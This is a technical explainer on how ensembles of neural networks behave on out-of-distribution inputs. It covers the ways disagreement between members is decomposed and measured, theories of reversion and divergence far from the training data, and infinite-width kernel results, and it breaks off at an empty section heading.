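# How Ensembles of Neural Networks Behave on Out-of-Distribution Inputs

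## What an ensemble is and how its uncertainty is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by lowering the network's average error, or loss, on examples with known answers. An ensemble is a set of networks, called members, trained separately on the same task. Its prediction is the average of its members' predictions. Ensembles were first used because this average is usually more accurate than a single network's prediction. Engineers now also use them to flag uncertain predictions. If the members' predictions for an input disagree, the training data were consistent with more than one answer, and it may be wise to withhold the prediction or hand the case to a person.

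People most want such a warning for inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a scan from a new type of machine, or a snowy road when every training picture shows summer. The method relies on the members making confident predictions that conflict on such inputs, and they may do so. But they may also all make the same mistake or the same noncommittal guess, and then a measure of conflict gives no warning.

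### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described the now-standard method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train five networks of the same design on the whole training set, each with its own random starting weights and random ordering of the examples. The networks train independently, so they can be trained at the same time on different machines. Each network outputs a probability distribution. For classification, this is a probability for every class. For regression, where the target is a number, it is a Gaussian (a bell curve), given by its mean and variance. The ensemble's prediction is the equally weighted average of the five distributions. An average of several Gaussians may not be a Gaussian, so for regression they replace it with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

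The training loss should also be a proper scoring rule, which means that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is one. For regression, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued against the common practice of training networks that each output a single number and using the spread of those numbers as the uncertainty. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, this method estimated the uncertainty less well than networks that also learned to predict a variance. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network misclassified 22.2% of images, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first five networks.

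Older ensemble methods gave each member different data. In bagging, each model trains on a random resample of the dataset that contains, on average, about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bagging and got worse results. The members of a deep ensemble therefore have the same data and design, and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices during training.

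### Why a different seed gives a different network

Training the same neural network twice can produce different models, because its loss has many low points and small chance differences in training decide which one a run reaches. An ordinary linear regression has a single best solution, which every run finds. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of these chance differences: the starting weights, the order of the examples, random alterations of the training images, and tiny numerical differences between runs of the low-level routines that do the arithmetic.

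In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks that started from different random weights reached similar accuracy, but their final weight vectors were almost at right angles to each other, and the networks gave different labels to many of the same images. Snapshots of a network from a single training run made much more similar predictions.

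The random seed changes which images a network gets wrong far more than how many. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports results from 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. But the networks disagreed widely on individual images. For example, 36.2% of them classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly.

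A theorem by Jiang and colleagues (2021), for which Jordan gives a short proof, also links such splits to error. Suppose that, among the inputs that a given share of training runs assign to a class, the same share belongs to that class. Then two independently trained networks disagree, on average, exactly as often as a single network is wrong. This is a good reason to take disagreement seriously on familiar data, but the theorem does not guarantee that the condition still holds when the inputs come from a different population.

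Researchers have disagreed about which source of randomness does most to make trained networks differ. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights mattered more than the order of the examples. Jordan found that any one source produces as much variation in accuracy as all of them together after long training, but less in short runs, so training length may explain part of the disagreement. Jordan also trained two networks identically, except that one weight in one of them was multiplied by 1.001 at the start. After 128 passes through the data, the two disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

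Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied this sensitivity by itself by removing all randomness from training. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two reach different solutions, but the same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not remove the difference, which suggests that the two compute different functions. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones. This is a problem for anyone who builds an ensemble by fine-tuning one pre-trained model several times, because the copies have less room to differ. For some language models, however, longer pre-training made fine-tuning less stable.

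A different sample of training data would have produced a different network, just as a different seed would. A deep ensemble varies the seed but not the data, so it misses the uncertainty that comes from the data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured this uncertainty by training ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of each dataset. It was 0.21 times as large as the uncertainty from seeds on CIFAR-10, 0.42 times on news articles, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.55 on a set of 900 skin-lesion images. A deep ensemble therefore captures the larger part of the uncertainty from the two sources, at least on these four classification tasks.

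### Unfamiliar inputs and the scores that researchers use

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Much of the research concerns covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally. Training inputs x follow P_train(x), later inputs follow a different distribution P_OOD(x), and the label y follows the same conditional distribution P(y | x) in both cases. A classifier trained on photographs and then given sketches of the same kinds of object faces covariate shift, because a sketched dog is still a dog. A digit classifier given a picture of a shoe faces a worse problem, because none of its ten possible answers is right.

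*From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023), an interactive explainer from Google's PAIR research group, gives the usual reason for expecting ensembles to help. Little constrains a network's predictions away from the training data, so each member makes its own overconfident prediction, and averaging conflicting predictions gives a less confident one. This explanation depends on how trained networks behave in practice, and experiments in which single networks' predictions move toward the same constant are evidence against it.

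Three scores recur in the tests. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match long-run frequencies. When a calibrated model assigns 80% probability to each of many predictions, about 80% of them are correct. AUROC, used for OOD detection, is the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one, so random ranking gives 0.5.

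Each of these metrics can mislead on its own. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether their size is sensible. A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing one input from another. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) include a baseline that makes the same prediction for every input, and its calibration error rounded to zero on one of their datasets. They rely mainly on NLL, which only the true distribution minimises on average, but a better NLL may come from either more accurate predictions or better uncertainty estimates.

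### Two ways to divide total uncertainty

An ensemble's averaged prediction can be uncertain because its members' individual predictions are uncertain or because those predictions disagree. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives two ways to separate these contributions, one based on entropy and the other on variance.

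Entropy suits classification. For a distribution p over classes it is H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50:50. Let M members predict the distributions p₁ to p_M, and let p̄ be their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is total uncertainty. The sum on the right is member uncertainty, the average of the members' individual uncertainties. The remaining term, I, is the disagreement between members. It is called mutual information because it equals the information that the label would provide about which member had been picked at random.

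The disagreement I can be rewritten as the average over members of Σₖ pₘₖ log₂(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ), where pₘₖ is the probability that member m gives to class k and p̄ₖ is the ensemble's probability for that class. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the member's prediction from the ensemble's. Because a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, I is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. For M members, I cannot exceed log₂ M, which is 1 bit for two members.

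For regression the natural quantity is variance. If member m predicts mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, then

total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

When each member predicts a mean and a variance, member uncertainty is the average of the variances, and disagreement is the variance of the means. Two members that predict 10 and 14, each with variance 1, have a member uncertainty of 1 and a disagreement of 4, which add up to a total uncertainty of 5.

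Much of the literature calls member uncertainty "aleatoric", meaning noise in the world that no amount of data would remove, and disagreement "epistemic", meaning ignorance that more data could remove. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes the entropy version as standard in OOD detection, in choosing which new examples to label, and in deciding when a model should decline to answer. The two names are interpretations, because the formulas only compare the networks' outputs. They can't be used to tell whether a member predicts 50:50 because the outcome is truly random or because the network can't process the input properly.

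Both identities are exact, but they measure slightly different things. The variance of the means depends only on where the members' predictions are centred. Two members that both predict 12, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 9, have zero disagreement by this measure, although their forecasts differ considerably. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) similarly notes that when predictions have several peaks, mutual information captures conflicts that variance misses. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the measures roughly match when every member's prediction is close to Gaussian with about the same variance, and diverge otherwise.

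*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports the main objections to mutual information, including a proof by Wimmer and colleagues (2023) that it is not highest under complete ignorance. With two classes, for example, an ensemble whose predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 seems to represent complete ignorance, and its mutual information is about 0.28 bits. If half the members are instead certain of one class and half of the other, it is 1 bit. The paper also cites Tomov and colleagues (2025), who found that estimates of epistemic uncertainty fall to near-random performance when the labels are noisy. Variance computed class by class avoids the formal objections, but it would still be zero whenever all members made identical predictions.

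### The best guess without looking at the input

Suppose that a model had to make the same prediction for every input. The best it could do on the training data is the optimal constant solution (OCS), which Kang and colleagues define as

f* = arg min over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

where y₁ to y_N are the training labels, L is the loss, and f is one fixed prediction. The inputs do not appear in the formula. The answer depends on the labels and on the choice of loss, and for the three most common losses it is simple.

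With cross-entropy, the OCS is the set of label frequencies. If a share qₖ of the labels belongs to class k, the average loss of a constant prediction f is the entropy of q plus the divergence of q from f. The entropy does not depend on f, and the divergence is zero only when f equals q.

With squared error, the OCS is the mean label. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives Σᵢ (f − yᵢ) = 0, which only the mean satisfies.

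With a Gaussian likelihood, where the network outputs a mean and a variance, the OCS is the mean and the variance of the training labels. For a given mean, the average loss is, up to constants, log v + S/v, where v is the predicted variance and S the average squared distance of the labels from that mean. It is lowest at v = S. (Kang and colleagues print this expression as the formula for the standard deviation, but it is the variance.)

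In regression, Vieira and colleagues use the OCS, a Gaussian fitted to the training labels, as their trivial baseline. Kang and colleagues proposed that networks' predictions tend to move towards the OCS as inputs become more OOD, which is known as reversion. If all members of an ensemble revert fully, their predictions coincide and disagreement is zero. In regression, the ensemble's total variance then equals the variance of the training labels, which is usually large. But members trained with squared error alone do not predict a variance, so if they reverted fully, the ensemble would predict the average label and give no sign of uncertainty.

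Even in classification, the OCS has high entropy only if the classes are reasonably balanced. In MolHIV, a dataset of molecules that Vieira and colleagues use, about 3.5% of cases are positive. The OCS therefore assigns a probability of roughly 96.5% to the negative class, and its entropy is only about 0.22 bits. A network that had reverted completely to the OCS on such data would appear quite confident.

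### Two members and two classes

For example, an ensemble might have two members trained to choose between class A and class B on equal numbers of each, so that the OCS is 50:50. The table shows three possible pairs of predictions for a new input, with uncertainties in bits.

| Probability of A, by member | Averaged prediction | Total uncertainty | Member uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
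| 0.99 and 0.01 (conflict) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 (shared caution) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 (shared confidence) | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

People build ensembles for cases like the conflicting pair. Each member's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, but the average of the two predictions is 50:50, with an entropy of 1 bit. The difference of 0.92 bits measures the disagreement between the members.

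The cautious pair and the confident pair both have zero disagreement. If the input is unfamiliar and the true class is B, the cautious ensemble has done as well as could be expected, with an NLL of 1 bit, while the confident one has made a serious error, with an NLL of 6.6 bits. A system that raises an alarm only when disagreement is high would flag neither prediction. Vieira and colleagues call near-zero disagreement epistemic collapse when it occurs because the members have learned nearly the same function, whether or not that function outputs the OCS.

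Total uncertainty separates caution from confidence, but it is 1 bit for both the cautious pair and the conflicting pair. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, and so is its NLL, whichever class is correct. This doesn't affect decisions that depend only on the averaged probabilities, but it matters when someone wants to know why the ensemble is unsure, for instance to decide whether more training data would help.

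Reporting disagreement and member uncertainty side by side distinguishes all three rows, but it cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input on which both members have reverted to the OCS from a familiar input whose label is as random as a coin toss. Two well-trained members should also predict 0.50 and 0.50 on the familiar input. The usual terminology would classify the ensemble's ignorance of the unfamiliar input entirely as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise that no data could reduce.

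Disagreement can fall even if members revert only part of the way. If the conflicting pair moves from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.70 and 0.30, total uncertainty stays at 1 bit while disagreement falls from 0.92 to about 0.12. On an unfamiliar input, differences between members raise disagreement and reversion lowers it. When reversion has the larger effect, members can disagree less on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and a detector that relies on disagreement will then have an AUROC below 0.5.

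## What theory predicts far from the training data

Some theorems imply that a network's output grows without limit far from the training data, and others imply that it shrinks towards a constant. Both kinds are correct under their own assumptions, but they have opposite consequences for how much an ensemble's members disagree.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Most of these results concern networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. While the set of active units (those with positive input) stays fixed, the whole network computes a single affine function, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix and a is a vector. V and a depend on which units are active, so the input space splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the network is affine on each.

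A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions, and its output is linear within each. An input moving outwards from the origin along a ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it, so it eventually enters a region where it stays. Beyond that last boundary, the output changes linearly with distance. Xu and colleagues (2021) proved that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent converge to linear functions along every direction from the origin. Such networks can extrapolate a linear target if the training data are diverse enough, but they fail to extrapolate most nonlinear ones.

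Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted small networks to the curve x² between −3 and 3 and evaluated them outside that interval. A ReLU network continues roughly along the tangent at x = 3, which is 6x − 9. At x = 10 this line gives 51, while the true value is 100. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, also grew linearly. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The failure depends on the target function. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, and a ReLU network extrapolates it almost perfectly if the corner lies inside the training interval.

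In regression, this straight-line growth helps an ensemble flag inputs far from the data. Suppose that, far from the data, two members follow the lines 2x and 3x. Their average is 2.5x and each lies x/2 away from it, so the variance of the means is x²/4, which is 0.25 at x = 1 and 25 at x = 10. Unless all members have the same slope along the ray, disagreement eventually grows with the square of the distance and passes any fixed alarm threshold.

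The error can grow even faster. If the true function is x², the average prediction of these two members at x = 10 is 25, which is wrong by 75, or 15 standard deviations of their predictions. At x = 100 the average is wrong by 9,750, or 195 standard deviations. The members disagree enough to trigger an alarm in both cases, but error bars based on their disagreement would be far too short.

### Classifiers settle on a fixed score

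A classifier uses the softmax function to turn its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. The probability of class k is proportional to exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit of that class. As an input moves outward along a ray, each logit of a ReLU network eventually changes at a constant rate. If one logit rises faster than all the others, the probability of its class tends to 1. Hein and colleagues (2019) used this argument to prove that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data.

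The two lines that made regression members disagree can make classifiers agree. Suppose the logit for class A exceeds the logit for class B by 2x in one member and by 3x in the other. At x = 1, the members give A probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. At x = 10, both probabilities are within one hundred-millionth of 1. The gap between the members' logit differences has grown tenfold, but their disagreement has nearly disappeared. If the slopes had opposite signs, the probability of A would approach 1 in one member and 0 in the other as x grew, and disagreement would approach its maximum of 1 bit.

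*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) shows how an ensemble's uncertainty scores behave when one coordinate of an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor and the others stay fixed. For each member, the input ends up in an unbounded region where that member is affine. If the matrix V of this affine map has no zero entries for any member, each logit goes to plus or minus infinity, the softmax saturates, and small changes to the input stop affecting the probabilities. Four common scores then approach fixed values: the highest class probability, the variance of the members' probabilities averaged over classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and mutual information.

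To show that a single network also becomes fully confident, Ulmer and Cinà must further assume that no two logits change at the same rate in the scaled coordinate. Otherwise, two classes could tie for the fastest growth, and their probabilities would keep a fixed ratio.

If every member meets both conditions, each becomes certain of one class. Member uncertainty then falls to zero, and the final disagreement equals the entropy of the proportions of members that settle on each class. With five members and two classes, a 5–0 split gives 0 bits, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. A detector would miss the input with the 5–0 split and flag the other two.

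Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot detect OOD inputs reliably. For ensembles, this means only that reliable detection is not guaranteed. The theorem shows that the score stops changing but not at what level, and they leave open how that level depends on the differences between members. An ensemble whose members disagree on most distant inputs would satisfy the theorem and still be a good detector. In their experiments on two-dimensional data, an ordinary ensemble had wide, open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. The pattern was weaker in an "anchored" ensemble, which is trained in a way that encourages members to differ.

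The condition on V fails when a decision boundary runs parallel to the scaled axis. In the single network plotted, about 6.3% of points had a matrix with at least one zero. The theory also has a more practical limitation, because many inputs cannot grow forever. A pixel has a maximum brightness, and a categorical variable such as blood type has no size to multiply.

### How outputs could shrink instead

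Kang and colleagues analyse inputs that stay within a fixed size. Their theory of reversion concerns the network

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)) …)

where W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices of its L layers and σ applies the ReLU to every entry. The layers have no biases, which are constants that a network adds whatever the input. Labels are +1 or −1, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Every input has length at most 1. The loss is exp(−y f(x)), and training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

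The first step in the argument is that features, the vectors that hidden layers compute, must be fairly large on familiar inputs. Suppose the network fits all N training examples with margin γ, so that yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ γ for each. Multiplying a vector by a layer's matrix scales its length by at most the matrix's operator norm, and applying a ReLU never lengthens it. If the operator norms of the layers after layer j multiply to at most C₀, then the output is at most C₀ times as large as the features at layer j, so those features must have size at least γ/C₀ on every training example. A generalisation bound extends this result to new inputs from the same distribution, with a correction that shrinks as N grows.

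The central theorem describes how the output can collapse on other inputs. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Earlier work showed that under gradient flow, as the loss approaches zero, the weights approach, up to an overall scale, a stationary point of the problem of minimising their total squared size while keeping a margin of at least 1. In a deep network, the best solution to that problem has weight matrices that are close to rank one. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ multiplies the vector u by the component of its input along v, so an input at right angles to v produces zero.

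For each layer j, Kang and colleagues define a projection Aⱼ onto one such direction. If the OOD features at any layer have an average projection of size at most ε, then the average size of the final output is at most about

C₀(ε + r)

where r allows for matrices that are not exactly rank one. Features that miss the special direction at one layer therefore lead to a small output, because the later layers cannot amplify them enough to compensate.

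The formula that Kang and colleagues print for r is too loose to support this conclusion. It is C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L), with C₂ a constant, and it tends to 1 as the number of layers L grows, so the bound stays at about C₀ or above. The assumed limits on the weights already keep the output below C₀ for every input of length 1 or less, whether or not it resembles the training data. One line earlier in the proof, the remainder is √(c^(2/L) (L+1)/L − 1), with c another constant, which does tend to zero. For c = 1 it equals 1/√L, which is 0.32 for ten layers and 0.1 for a hundred. With the "−1" restored, the result gives a useful guarantee for very deep networks and a weak one for the depths in common use. The proof also assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the weight-size problem, while the earlier results guarantee only a stationary point.

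Kang and colleagues also add a single bias b to the last layer, so the network outputs b once the features have faded to zero. They show that training makes b proportional to Σₖ yₖ, summed over the margin points. These are the training examples with the smallest value of y f(x), which the network comes closest to misclassifying. The OCS for this loss is b = ½ log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of +1 labels. When the classes are balanced, the OCS is zero, and b is also zero if the margin points are balanced.

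Neither result completes the explanation, and Kang and colleagues present the missing steps as hypotheses. The theorem does not prove that OOD features leave the nearly rank-one space. The researchers expect this because training never adjusts the network on OOD inputs, so nothing makes the features of those inputs line up with the weights. The features can still line up by chance or by design. When the researchers altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, the features became larger than those of the original images.

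The other missing step is to show that the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. Suppose 90% of the labels are +1, but the margin points, which are the difficult examples near the boundary, are half +1 and half −1. The OCS is then ½ log 9, or about 1.1, while the sum over margin points is zero. A network whose features vanished would predict 50:50 instead of 90:10. Even with the right mix, the proposition determines the bias only up to a factor.

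Whether all members of an ensemble reach the same final constant matters more than whether that constant is the optimal constant solution (OCS). Members with different margin points may have different biases, so they may still disagree somewhat after their features have faded.

### Longer inputs and new directions

The network that Kang and colleagues analyse can both revert and diverge. Because it has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number c also multiplies the output by c, so f(cx) = c f(x). For example, if a familiar input of length 1 gives an output of 1 and an unfamiliar input of the same length gives 0.01, the network has nearly reverted on the unfamiliar input. Stretching that unfamiliar input to length 1,000 raises the output to 10, and the network is then more confident than it was on the familiar input. The divergence theorems concern inputs whose length goes to infinity,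 whereas the reversion theorem covers the direction of inputs within a bounded ball.

This suggests which theory to apply to a given problem. A rotated digit or a blurred photograph has pixel values in the usual range, so the input vector mainly changes direction. A temperature in the wrong units, or a price that has risen for decades since the training data ended, is closer to the case where the vector grows longer.

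Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two differently. They attribute convergence towards a constant to bounded outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs, and they claim divergence only for regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation.

Bounded outputs alone do not explain reversion, because a bound stops the output from growing but does not make it approach the OCS. A softmax probability that tends to 1 is bounded, yet it is the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described. Similarly, the sigmoid network fitted to x² levelled off near 20 and 23, while the OCS for evenly spread training points is 3, the average of x² between −3 and 3.

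A layer norm rescales a layer's activations, separately for each input, so that they have mean zero and a fixed spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek and Whittle (2025) proved that an infinitely wide network with at least one layer norm has a bounded output however far the input lies from the data. A broad class of networks without one can produce extremely large outputs. In a network without biases, the layer norm cancels the length of the input, so f(cx) = f(x) for any c > 0. Disagreement between such members therefore stays constant along a ray from the origin, at a level that depends on the direction. Normalisation prevents the outputs from growing without limit, but it does not make the members agree. It is not necessary for reversion either, since Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in networks with and without it.

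Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs. Simple geometry makes it plausible that dimension matters, but this is unproven. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. A random high-dimensional vector would therefore be nearly orthogonal to the single input direction that a rank-one weight matrix responds to. Unlike random vectors, though, real OOD images share edges and textures with the training images, so some of their features may align well with the weights.

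### Whether infinitely wide members still differ

Most theory specific to ensembles concerns the infinite-width limit, where a network's layers grow ever wider. The main tool is the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ moves the prediction at x. In a network of finite width, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. As the layers widen, under a suitable scaling of the weights, it approaches a function that is the same for every seed and constant throughout training.

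In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch infers from this that infinitely wide members all converge to one predictor and that their disagreement vanishes. He suggests that this limit may support his own explanation of why disagreement falls in larger models, but calls the connection speculative. The formula for the trained network shows that the inference is wrong for networks trained in the standard way.

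He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give that formula for an infinitely wide network trained until its squared error is zero. Let X be the training inputs and Y their labels, and let f₀ be the function that the network computes before training. Then

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)), with Q(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

Training corrects the errors Y − f₀(X) on the training inputs, and Q(x) determines how much of each correction carries over to x. Rearranging gives

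f(x) = Q(x)Y + [f₀(x) − Q(x) f₀(X)]

All members share Q and Y, so the first term is the same for every member. The bracketed term differs because each member has its own f₀. At infinite width, f₀ is still random. It is a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. The bracketed term is zero on training inputs, so all members agree there, but it is generally nonzero elsewhere.

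An example with a single training point shows how disagreement returns away from the training data. Suppose that the initial functions have variance 1 at both the training point and a new point, with correlation c between their values there, and that Q at the new point is q. After training, the variance across members at the new point is 1 − 2qc + q². If the new point coincides with the training point, q and c are both 1 and the variance is 0. The variance is 0.75 if q and c are both 0.5, and 1 if both are 0, the same as before training.

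Even infinitely wide ensemble members differ away from the training data. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022) separated the variance that remains at infinite width from the variance that disappears, in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*. At finite width the neural tangent kernel is also random, so members differ both in their initial functions and in how they learn from the same examples. The variance terms that involve kernel noise shrink in proportion to 1/width, while the term from the initial functions alone remains. They checked this scaling on small subsets of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, using ensembles of 100 linearised networks, which are networks replaced by their first-order approximation around the starting weights.

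Kirsch's conclusion holds if the initial function is removed. Kobayashi and colleagues did this by subtracting each network's initial function from its output before training. This leaves only Q(x)Y, which is identical for all members at infinite width. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies another model of this kind. Its ensemble members are random-feature regressors, which are in effect networks where only the last layer learns, and that layer's weights start at zero. Every member therefore begins as the zero function, and all members converge to the same predictor as the number of features grows.

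The lasting part of the variance is sometimes less useful for detection than the other part. Kobayashi and colleagues trained linearised ensembles on 1,000 MNIST digits and used their variance to detect pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.978 when only the initial functions varied, 0.935 when only the kernel varied, and 0.962 when both did. For ensembles trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on photographs of house numbers, the order reversed, with 0.510 for the initial functions alone, 0.567 for the kernel alone, and 0.532 for both. When they trained a large image network (WideResNet 28-10) on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, under conditions outside the theory, subtracting the initial function improved detection on most of the OOD datasets, although they counted differences as improvements at a lenient threshold of p < 0.2.

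The infinite-width formula also describes a kind of reversion, but one that makes the members disagree. When the kernel between x and every training input is close to zero, Q(x) is too, and each member's prediction returns to its own f₀(x). The members' f₀ are different random functions that don't depend on the training data. In the theory of Kang and colleagues, by contrast, the members revert to a bias that is determined by the training labels and may be the same for all of them.

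The difference comes from what training does to the features. The infinite-width results apply to the lazy regime, in which the weights and features barely change during training. In the analysis of Kang and colleagues, training runs until the weight matrices are nearly rank one, and the initial weights have little influence on the result. Practical networks learn features but have limited depth and training time, so neither theory establishes how their disagreement will behave.

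### What the variance of wide members measures

Even where members do differ, the size of the difference may not correspond to a standard notion of uncertainty. Bayesian statistics updates a prior distribution over functions on the data and measures uncertainty by the spread of the resulting posterior. He et al. explain why an ordinary deep ensemble does not sample such a posterior, even at infinite width. The initial functions have covariance K, but training extends corrections from the training points to other inputs according to a different kernel, Θ. The ensemble would sample a posterior only if K and Θ were proportional, but Θ includes contributions from training all layers, while K matches only the last layer's contribution.

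He et al. add a fixed random function to each member before training, which supplies the missing variance. In the infinite-width limit, the modified members are samples from a true posterior with Θ as the prior covariance. They also prove, assuming infinitely many members, that the modified ensemble's variance is at least as large as a standard deep ensemble's, which is at least as large as that of networks in which only the last layer learns. The modified ensemble and the last-layer networks each correspond to a Bayesian model, and a standard deep ensemble is too confident compared with the first model and too cautious compared with the second.

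Tests suggest that the modified ensembles' extra caution helps mainly when the shift is large. In one test, ensembles trained on 700,000 flights from early 2008 predicted delays later in the year. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones when there was little shift, but their performance fell less as the shift grew. They also made far fewer confident errors when trained on digits and tested on letters, but there was no clear difference when the ensembles were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

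Dern and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion from their random-feature models. They assume each member has more features than training examples, so it can fit the data exactly. The average prediction of infinitely many such members then equals that of one infinitely wide model at every input. The variance across members is therefore the average squared difference between a finite model and the infinitely wide one, which measures how much a prediction would change if the model had more capacity.

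Whether this also measures ignorance depends on the distribution of the features. If the features are Gaussian, the variance across members equals

s(x) · h² / (D − N − 1)

where s(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process at x, h² is a constant that depends on the training data, D is the number of features and N is the number of training examples. Disagreement then rises and falls with a Bayesian measure of uncertainty, but its size depends on the width. With six training examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 cuts it about tenfold, although the data are the same. An alarm threshold chosen for one width would be wrong for another. With ReLU features, even the proportionality breaks down. In an example with six training points and 200 such features, Dern and colleagues found that the variance across members and the Gaussian-process variance differed substantially across the input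 range.

The equality between a large ensemble and one wide model holds for every input, including OOD inputs. In this setting, ensembles are therefore no more accurate under distribution shift than a single model of the same total size. Dern and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ordinary networks on California house prices, where ensembles and single larger networks with equal numbers of parameters had about the same error. These results weaken the case for ensembles as better predictors. Disagreement between ensemble members may still be useful as a warning, because the inputs on which extra capacity would change the prediction may often be unfamiliar ones, though the theory doesn't guarantee this.

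Jain and Bates defend ensembles with a frequentist argument, one that treats the training set as a random sample. For two classes and many training examples, they show that the Bayesian mutual information is approximately

v / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability of one class and v is the variance of the model's estimate of it. The variance v shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training examples. The result is in natural units, and dividing it by 0.69 gives bits. They then prove that their reweighting method, a form of the bootstrap, gives the right value in the limit of large n. The estimate splits exactly into a part from the data and a part from the random seed, and a deep ensemble approximates the seed part, which was the larger one in their tests.

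The formula also indicates why reversion makes mutual information a weaker warning signal. A given variance v adds about 25 times as much to mutual information when p is 0.99 as when it is 0.5. For small differences between members, the same approximation holds with p replaced by the ensemble's averaged prediction. If members trained on balanced classes revert towards 50:50, mutual information falls both because their predictions move closer together and because the same variance adds less to it near the middle.

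The guarantee of Jain and Bates is weakest for OOD inputs. It requires that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities for every input, and that enough data would identify that setting. Neural networks generally violate the second requirement, since reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights without changing the function. That ambiguity is harmless, but networks can also agree wherever there are training data and differ elsewhere. More data from the same distribution would not determine which of them is right about inputs that the distribution never produces.

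## Experiments on single networks that fall back to a constant

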